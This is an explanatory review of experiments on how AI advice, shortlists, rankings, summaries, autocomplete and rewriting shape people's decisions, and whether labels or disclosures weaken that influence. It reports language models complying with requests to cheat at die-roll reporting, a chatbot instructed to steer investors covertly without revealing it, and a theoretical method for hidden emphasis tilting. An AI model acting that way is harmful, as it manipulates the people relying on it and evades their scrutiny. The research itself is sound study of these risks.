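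People may give up control in exchange for a better outcome. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments in which participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each option either gave participants control, letting them approve or refuse its proposal, or acted automatically. Each also had a better or worse expected outcome, such as a 21% or 3% return on investments, or a 95% or 75% accurate match from a dating service. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.

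The table shows the average preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

| Experiment | Algorithm offers the better outcome | Algorithm offers the worse outcome | Algorithm leaves the user in control | Algorithm acts automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 4.97 | 2.57 | 3.99 | 3.49 |
| Investment with £1 of real money | 5.11 | 3.07 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
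| Imagined dating service | 4.19 | 2.89 | 4.36 | 2.66 |

For investments, the return mattered far more than control, while for dating, control mattered slightly more than accuracy. Schaap and Bosse conclude that control is unimportant when real money is involved. The stakes were too small to support this conclusion, because the difference between a 3% and a 21% return on £1 is only 18 pence. Someone who gives up control over £1 may still want a say over a pension or a town budget.

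Like the study of consulting, drafting and acting, these experiments measured which arrangement people chose, not how much they deferred to the AI under that arrangement.

### When people can overrule a system

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why people with formal authority to overrule a system may not do so. They may fear the consequences if they overrule the system and it was right, or feel unqualified to challenge a calculation they could not do themselves. If they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic even though a person signed it, which is called "quasi-automation".

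One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS doesn't say how often they would have reached the same decision without the tool.

*Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, published by People Managing People, reports an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. The audit found that police followed Viogén's recommendation 95% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how often the recommendation changed their decision. If officers judging alone would have agreed with Viogén in 95% of cases, it may have changed nothing. If they would have agreed in only 50%, it changed their decision in at least 45% of cases.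 An organisation can only tell how much Viogén influenced officers by recording what they thought before they saw the score. Kaan Esendemir, an architect of business AI systems, told People Managing People that companies usually record the final outcome but don't always record the disagreement.

Poland's employment service offers better evidence that formal authority can be useless in practice. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to People Managing People, they had too many clients and too little training, and nobody had explained when a change was justified. Advisers had to explain a category only if they changed it, and some managers discouraged or banned changes because they attracted attention from above.

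These advisers let almost every classification stand, but they may have had no particular faith in the algorithm and could have reported plenty of doubt on a questionnaire about trust. Renaming the system would not have reduced anyone's caseload or stopped a manager from forbidding changes to its classifications.

### Delegation and dishonesty

When people hand a task to an AI, they also choose how precisely to instruct it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether vaguer instructions make it easier to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways:

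- They wrote a rule that stated what to report for each number on the die.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from.
- They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. The results were almost the same in two studies, the first with 597 people and the second with 801. In the second, people in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine, and about half did.

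Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong it feels to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine and never has to spell out a lie such as "if the die shows one, report six". The researchers were surprised that honesty also fell when people wrote rules, since someone who writes a rule can't claim to have left the method to the machine.

The way the researchers counted honesty may exaggerate the differences. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random settings would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. A random choice among the three sets of examples would have counted as honest 33% of the time. However, the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the counting method cannot explain all of the differences.

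In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. Participants described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the model for more of it than the human. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied.

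*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved people's behavior in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse.

In the die-roll experiments, the AI affected people's behaviour by letting them obtain a result without having to describe how, rather than by giving an opinion they deferred to. Similarly, a finance officer who would never write "ignore the worn surfacing at two sites" might tell a budgeting agent to keep playground costs as low as possible, then approve a budget that leaves those sites out.

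### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

In all these arrangements, the AI influences the person's choice or replaces it. A town could instead ask the officer and the AI for separate answers and bring in a second officer only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The data contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people.

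Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain varied from 0.2 to 6.6 points. To see where it comes from, suppose the officer is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are unrelated. Let C be the share of correct AI advice that people adopt after starting out wrong, and W the share of wrong AI advice that they adopt after starting out right. Then:

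accuracy with AI advice = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − W) + (1 − h) × a × C

accuracy with separate judgments = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term in both formulas covers cases in which the officer and the AI are both right from the start. The other two terms cover cases in which only the officer or only the AI is right. In those cases, the result depends on how the officer responds to the AI's advice or, when the two judge separately, on whether a second, equally able officer gets the answer right.

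Suppose the town has to approve or reject 1,000 contractors, and the officers are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Berger and colleagues found that people who started out wrong adopted correct advice in 34% of cases, and people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases. So C, the rate of switching to correct advice, is 0.34, and W, the rate of switching to wrong advice, is 0.20.

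| First officer and AI | Contractors | Correct decisions with AI advice | Correct decisions with separate judgments | Separate judgments, with tiebreakers as accurate as in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the officer right | 140 | 112 | 98 | 66 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 82 | 168 | 170 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 754 | 826 | 796 |

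The estimates in the fourth column are too optimistic because people and AIs tend to find the same cases difficult. The second person chose correctly 71% of the time when only the AI had been right, but 47% of the time when only the first person had been right. The last column uses those rates, which reduces the advantage over AI advice from about 7 points to about 4, close to the 4.45 the researchers observed.

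If the town gives the AI a more impressive label and officers become 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong, C rises to 0.44 and W to 0.30. With AI advice, the officers then make 764 correct decisions instead of 754, but they also abandon 42 correct answers because of that advice instead of 28. The label doesn't change the total for separate judgments, because nobody sees the AI's answer before judging and the formula therefore contains neither C nor W.

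The procedure takes more labor, because it needs a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree. They disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets. The second person also has to be good at the task. When the AI explained its advice, separate judgments were still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, but less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task that people working alone got right only 51% of the time.

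The researchers also only simulated the procedure, using answers people had already given without AI advice to calculate what every possible pair would have decided. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, and might judge it differently or try to find out what the AI had said. If the second officer can see the AI's answer, the label can influence the decision again.

Separate judgments also give the AI more power over the result, even though it doesn't influence anyone's thinking. In the contractor example, officers who receive AI advice switch to the AI's answer in about 29% of the cases where they initially disagree with it. When the officer and the AI judge separately and a second officer breaks ties, the final decision matches the AI's answer in about 64% of those cases, assuming tiebreakers are as accurate as those in the data. This is usually an improvement because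 the AI is right more often than the officers. But when the AI is wrong, the first officer can no longer reject its answer, so the town relies on the second officer to avoid the same mistake. Across the ten datasets, separate judgments were about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong.

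## How does an AI influence judgment when it selects, ranks or rewrites?

An AI that acts as a curator can change a decision without openly recommending anything. It can leave options out, put some of them first, stress one side in a summary, or suggest words that the person adopts. Experiments have found that order, emphasis and suggested wording shift people's opinions, often without people noticing the slant.

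Researchers measure this influence by randomly giving people different selections, orders or wordings and comparing what the groups then think or choose. This shows the average effect, but not which individuals would have decided differently. Weight of advice cannot measure this influence, because a curator gives the finance officer no figure to move towards and no recommendation to reject.

### Leaving options out

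Suppose the town has ten quotes for resurfacing its playgrounds, all within a $60,000 budget. The officer wants the surface that costs least per year of use.

| Quote | Price | Expected life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 12 years | $5,000 |
| B | $56,000 | 8 years | $7,000 |
| C | $52,000 | 8 years | $6,500 |
| D | $48,000 | 12 years | $4,000 |
| E | $45,000 | 10 years | $4,500 |
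| F | $42,000 | 7 years | $6,000 |
| G | $40,000 | 5 years | $8,000 |
| H | $33,000 | 6 years | $5,500 |
| I | $30,000 | 4 years | $7,500 |
| J | $27,000 | 3 years | $9,000 |

An officer who sees all ten quotes picks D. If the AI displays only A, B and G, under the heading "Three quotes within your budget", the officer applies the same rule and picks A, so the town pays $12,000 more for a surface that lasts just as long. Every statement on the screen is true, and the AI never recommends a quote.

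There are 120 ways to show three quotes out of ten. Someone who controlled the selection could make the officer pick any quote except G and J, the two worst, and even quote I would win if shown beside those two. The officer can also miss D without anyone intending to steer the choice, since an AI that picked three quotes at random would leave it out 70% of the time. A shortlist that included D would save the officer some reading at no cost to the town.

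Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, makes a theoretical argument that language models can steer people in a similar way. Asked about a new regulation, a model could truthfully stress either consumer protection or the cost of compliance. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, and the company running it can adjust those probabilities before the software picks a word:

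new probability ∝ original probability × e^bonus

In a simplified case, the model picks one of two equally likely emphases. A bonus of 0.69 for consumer protection doubles its odds, because e^0.69 is about 2, which moves the split from 50–50 to 67–33. Both emphases still appear and neither involves a false statement, so a person who reads one answer has nothing to object to. An auditor who asked the question hundreds of times could detect the tilt but not identify its source because, as Camargo proves, a different model with no bonus could produce exactly the same pattern of answers.

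### Putting some results first

A ranked list can have much the same effect as a shortlist, even when it keeps every option available, because people mostly read what comes first. The best-known experiments on this predate today's chatbots. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, which found that biased search rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more.

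In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments with a new election. Participants, most of them American, read short neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals to be Britain's prime minister, and said which one they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real webpages, but the order differed by group. One group's list ran from the most pro-Cameron to the most pro-Miliband, another's ran the opposite way, and a third's alternated between the two sides. Afterwards, participants said again how they would vote.

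The researchers measured the effect as a percentage increase:

vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

"Supporters" are the people in the two biased groups who chose the candidate their own list favoured. Their number rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment. This percentage is relative to the number of supporters before searching, and is not the share of people who changed their minds. If 100 out of 200 people supported the favoured candidate before searching, 139 would do so afterwards, so support would rise from 50% to about 70%.

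*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same method on 1,137 people who said they had no strong opinion on the topic they would research. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the artificial intelligence experiment, the number of people who supported the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, or from 50% to 63%.

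Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), the increase grew from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. The order of videos can also have an effect. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) reports an increase of 51.5% for the favoured candidate in an Australian election.

These figures probably overstate how much a ranking would influence the finance officer. The lists were extremely lopsided, the participants were undecided or had weak opinions, and most people in the 2017 study could not vote in the election they were reading about. Epstein led the original study and both replications described in detail here, so replications by unconnected teams would be more convincing. The researchers also set the order themselves, so the experiments show the effect a biased order can have but don't measure how biased an AI's rankings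 are in practice.

### Stressing one side in a summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write each summary about only the benefits or only the harms.

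The summaries drew only on the 12 results, so they gave readers no information that the control group lacked. Some claims in the summaries were false, but the control group saw the same claims in the results.

On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable than the control group's after a summary of benefits and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms. Each shift is about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, within the range of 5 to 15 that Jones and colleagues gave for typical persuasion studies. The comparison is rough because the topics and measures differ, but a summary that doesn't argue with the reader can apparently move opinions about as far as some messages written to persuade.

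Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle. The effects on people's stated willingness to consume the product or support its use were less consistent. Summaries of harms reduced each by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so this doesn't establish that harms are more persuasive.

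Xu and colleagues' participants could not click on the results, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. People who can open the sources might rely on a summary less, although many people skim search pages in the same way. The experiment also had no balanced summary and no summary without the "AI Overview" heading, so the shift could come from the one-sided emphasis, from reading some claims twice, or from the authority of the AI label. People with more general trust in AI moved further towards the benefit summaries, which suggests the label contributed. However, participants reported their trust after seeing the page, and those with more trust may have differed from the others in other ways.

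### Suggesting words that people adopt

A writing assistant can influence people while they are working out what they think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its text word by word. Depending on the participant, hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to go along with writers who argued the opposite.

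People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on survey answers were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the opinions in the suggestions must have caused the effects, not the mere presence of an assistant.

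Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was clear among those who took four to six minutes too.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had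 a stronger effect than the list.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. The opinions of participants who had the assistant again moved towards the position it suggested, while the control group's opinions did not change.

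Neither experiment was designed to identify the mechanism. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. In the first experiment, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions, so copying the AI's text cannot fully explain the effect. A writer who rejects a suggestion still has to read it, and may reply to it or restate the idea in other words.

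The explanation in *Reactive Writers* (2026) resembles the shortlist of quotes. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they considered. If a budgeting assistant keeps suggesting sentences about safety, an officer who agrees with each one may write a memo about safety and never mention the cost. The researchers note that their study is not strictly causal and that its implications are strongest for assistants that push an opinion.

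### Noticing the slant

Most people in these writing experiments did not notice that the assistant was one-sided. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 10% of participants whose views the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those it argued against, 30% noticed, but more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the later experiments, roughly three-quarters of participants described them that way, according to Science News. Asking people whether an AI influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

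Estimates of awareness also depend on how researchers ask. Epstein and colleagues asked participants whether anything about the search results had bothered them, and only 8.1% mentioned bias in their own words. The researchers acknowledge that this method misses people who noticed the bias but didn't mention it. In Epstein and Li's experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% of people shown biased results noticed the bias.

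People who notice a slant may still follow it. Among participants in the 2017 study who received no warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% in the group that mentioned bias and by 36.8% in the rest. Epstein and Li suggest that people may trust computer output too much. Alternatively, people who read more closely may have been both more likely to spot the bias and more affected by the pages. The study did not randomly assign who noticed the bias, so its data cannot separate these explanations.

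### Do warnings help?

The 2017 study randomly assigned people to search with no warning, with a banner that named the candidate the ranking favoured, or with the banner plus a label on every result showing which candidate that result favoured.

| Warning | Increase in support for the favoured candidate | Participants who mentioned bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
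| Banner and a label on each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The labels reduced the effect further, although they barely increased the number of people who mentioned bias. They may have worked by helping people find results that favoured the other candidate. Participants who saw the labels spent more time on results from the 16th onwards, where the list switched from favouring one candidate to favouring the other. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely, as expected from a list that favours neither candidate.

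Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. One possible reason for the difference from the search labels is that a searcher who learns of a bias can scroll down to the opposing pages, while a writer has no second set of suggestions to consult. People may also forget an earlier warning once they are busy writing. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear beside the suggestions as people write, just as the search labels appeared beside the results.

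The wording of the warning may matter as well. Dolan describes an explicit warning about bias, whereas Science News compares the warning the researchers tested to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice that general would give writers little idea of what to guard against.

"Seven other quotes are available", with a button to open them, would probably help the officer with three quotes more than "This list may be incomplete". This is an extrapolation from the search results, because none of these experiments tested a warning about omitted options.

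### Rewriting what a person has already written

When people ask an AI to improve a finished text, it can change the meaning, even though the judgment seems to stay with them, as Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. In their study of people writing essays, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. For example, if 10 essays in 100 would otherwise have been neutral, about 17 would be with extensive use.

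The researchers also had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before such tools were widely used. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. People who revised the same essays changed them less and in more varied ways, while the models tended to shift them in a similar direction.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and reached a milder conclusion. They found that models keep the core content when they polish a text but make writing styles more alike, reducing the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. The two findings may be compatible, because Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar. Embeddings reflect wording and tone as well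 as claims, so an essay's embedding can change even if its main point stays the same.

A change of tone alone can affect a decision. Suppose an inspector writes that the town must replace the swings at one site before summer, and an AI changes this to "the town may wish to consider replacing the swings". The proposed action is the same, but the town's finance officer is now more likely to put the work off.

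When an AI changes an inspector's memo, the memo still arrives under the inspector's name, so the officer reading it has no reason to apply whatever extra trust or doubt they would give an AI. The inspector may not have noticed the change either. Scientific peer review shows how this could matter on a larger scale. Abdulhai and colleagues examined the 21% of reviews at a recent AI conference that were AI-generated, and found that these gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the reviewers who used it may also have been more generous to begin with.

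### The same material as a selection or as advice

None of these experiments shows whether people follow an AI more when it appears to select material than when it openly gives advice. Xu and colleagues compared a summary with no summary, and the search experiments compared different orders of results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came closer by presenting the AI's arguments as either a list or autocomplete suggestions, but the two versions also differed in when people read the arguments and what they were doing as they read. Ma and colleagues' text classifier either named a category or only highlighted evidence, but it highlighted different words in each role.

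A direct test could give three groups of officers the same facts about each quote they see. The first group would see quotes A, B and G under "Three quotes within your budget", the second would see the same three under "Our AI recommends choosing one of these", and the third would see all ten quotes. The difference between the first two groups' choices would be the effect of the framed role, and the third group would show what the officers would have chosen without the AI's selection. The researchers would also need to let the first two groups open the other seven quotes and record who did, because officers who see a recommendation might look for alternatives, while those who see a neutral list might assume there are none worth checking.

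## Does knowing who is speaking, and for whom, weaken persuasion?

People often fail to notice that an AI is slanted, so an obvious remedy is to tell them that an AI wrote the message, or whose interests the message serves. Knowing one of these facts does not reveal the other. For example, a finance officer might know that an AI wrote the $60,000 playground proposal without knowing that a surfacing company supplied the AI.

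In the most precise test so far, labelling a written argument as AI-generated barely changed how persuasive it was. Experiments on conversations have had mixed results on whether people yield more to a partner they think is human. Telling investors that a bank had a financial interest in their choice did not detectably weaken the influence of the bank's chatbot. But warning people that an AI was biased against their political party reduced its influence by about a quarter.

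### Putting an AI's name on a written argument

In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice for or against the sacrifice, which the researchers credited either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice influenced people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. ChatGPT had argued both sides when asked repeatedly, so the advice could easily have gone the other way.

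*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the label itself. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that the message was "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that a policy expert with the same training had written it, and a third only that it was information. The messages were the same across the groups. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

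Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.1 points larger than with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Most people believed the label (95% in the AI group and 89% in the human group), so disbelief cannot explain the result.

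The AI label had no statistically significant effect on persuasion compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to +2.0 points, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The reduction could be larger relative to the human label, where the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.8 points. When Gallegos and colleagues analyzed only participants who had believed the label, the human expert's advantage grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants, it was 3.1 points and significant.

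The experiment may still understate the effect of a legally required notice. Both labels described the author as an expert, whereas a notice under a law such as the EU's AI Act might state only that an AI generated the text. But 31% of people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, so a notice would give them no new information.

Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. One plausible reason is that a picture of a collapsed swing is evidence only if it is a real photograph. But if readers can check the facts behind an argument that delay will make repairs more expensive, the strength of the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

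### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

Identity could matter more in a conversation. People may not want to back down in front of another person, which would favour the AI, or they may take a person more seriously than a machine.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chatted for two rounds with people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject, and argued against that belief. Some of the 955 participants were told that they were talking to an AI, and the others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

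The researchers never described the expert as human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly thought they had talked to a person, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. The experiment therefore compared an AI with a partner whose identity was ambiguous.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data. The more complex model here included the label, the chatbot's conversational style and all their interactions. A model with so many unnecessary terms can predict the data much worse than a simpler one, even if the label has a small real effect.

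A margin of error for the label would be more useful, but the article does not give one. For the difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs, it gives a margin of about 2.4 points. The margin for the label should be similar, because both comparisons split the same participants roughly in half. With the reported p-value of more than 0.25, this suggests that the true difference between "AI" and "expert" is probably under 4 points. A difference close to 4 points would still be large next to an average loss of confidence of 7 or 8 points.

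*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference. The chatbot was more persuasive when it was introduced as a human, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with the chatbot. When it was introduced as an AI, their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points. When the same chatbot was introduced as a human, such as a journalist or a communication student, the fall was 5.9 points larger (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2).

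Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of those given that description. The excluded people started with beliefs similar to the rest, but people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had lost 7 points of confidence, like the AI group, including them would have reduced the gap to about 4 points.

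Both studies are compatible with a true difference of 3 or 4 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because people pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health, and because attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since the earlier experiment. Their participants rated the "AI" as less neutral than the "human" and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

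Neither study supports the idea that chatbots change minds mainly because people see machines as impartial. People who knew they were talking to an AI still changed their minds, so the studies also give little reason to think that a chatbot needs to hide what it is to be persuasive, though posing as a person might give it some extra influence.

### A chatbot that works for the bank

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether people resist advice when they know someone profits from their choice. In this online experiment at the University of Bayreuth, investors first decided how much of 100 units of play money to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while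 Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

For any payment except the break-even amount, one provider is better whatever the index does. The amount an investor ends up with is proportional to:

(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final percentage fee)

Someone who pays in 50 units per period gets 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 with provider A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with provider B, so A is better. For someone who pays in 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The two providers give equal amounts at about 67 units. Changes in the index multiply both figures by the same factor, so the correct choice does not depend on luck or the investor's attitude to risk. The experiment can therefore show whether persuasion made people's decisions worse.

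Of the 2,100 investors in the main experiment, 300 received no advice and the rest chatted with one of three advisers:

- A chatbot introduced only as an AI adviser.
- The same chatbot, introduced as their bank's.
- Another participant with no particular financial expertise.

The researchers randomly chose which provider each adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbot to steer investors subtly towards that provider and never to reveal that it was promoting one. Investors with the bank's chatbot read that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Investors with a human adviser read that the adviser would receive such a bonus. Neither group learned the size of the bonus (£2.50) or which provider triggered it.

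The table shows the share of investors who chose the better provider. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human without expertise | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

The last column measures the adviser's overall influence on a scale from 0 (everyone ignored the adviser) to 100 (everyone followed it). The bank's chatbot scored 2 points higher than the neutral one, although the researchers had expected the disclosure to make people more sceptical.

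Based on the published standard errors, this 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The disclosure could therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence by about 7 of its 53 points, but probably not by much more. The estimate is less precise for the investors who most needed protection, those whose chatbot promoted the worse provider. Among them, the disclosure could have raised the share choosing well by up to about 9 points, less than a third of the 29 points by which the neutral chatbot had lowered it.

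These calculations assume that the groups were otherwise comparable. Greubel and colleagues ran the versions one after another on different days in April and May 2026, rather than randomly assigning investors to them. The two chatbot groups did, however, have broadly similar backgrounds.

It is also unclear how many investors took in the notice, because the comprehension questions covered how often they allocated their money and how much they had, but not the bank's bonus. Investors were almost equally satisfied with the bank's chatbot (3.87 out of 5) and the neutral one (3.93). If the notice had made them suspicious, the gap would probably have been larger. They also had little reason to be suspicious, because with average index returns, choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 9 pence. People might read a notice about their pension more carefully.

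The human advisers wrote their own messages, so their smaller influence does not show that people resist humans more than AIs. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it which adviser was human, and the chatbot's conversations scored higher. Those ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in influence. In a smaller additional group, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence. When they promoted the worse provider, only 38.4% of their investors chose the better one.

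The disclosure result may extend beyond investing. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products. Telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

### Why less trust may not mean less persuasion

People can distrust a source and still be convinced by its arguments. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of corrections to health misinformation. People found AI-generated corrections better argued than human-written ones but thought the source less credible. Labeling a correction "AI-written" made it less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

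But judging the argument instead of the source does not always protect people. The chatbots in the investment experiment argued from the providers' fees, which investors could see, in 91% of conversations. A chatbot could truthfully tell someone investing 50 units per period that provider B takes only 3% of the final value while provider A takes 9%. The investor could confirm both numbers and choose B, but B would be the worse choice because the fee on each payment matters more for small investments.

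A loss of trust can also be too small to change a choice. Suppose an investor expects to pick the better provider 64% of the time alone and thinks the bank's chatbot recommends it 90% of the time. If reading about the bonus lowers that second figure to 75%, the investor trusts the chatbot less but still has good reason to follow it, because 75% is above 64%. The chatbot actually recommended the better provider about 50% of the time, because the researchers randomly chose which provider it promoted, but investors could not work that out from the notice.

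The finance officer would face a similar problem with an AI supplied by a surfacing company. If the officer knew that the company's system inflates its estimates by $10,000, they could correct a $60,000 recommendation to $50,000. If they knew only that the company profits from repairs, they could reasonably subtract nothing or $30,000.

### Saying which way an AI leans

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gave people more specific information about a source's bias. Each of the 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

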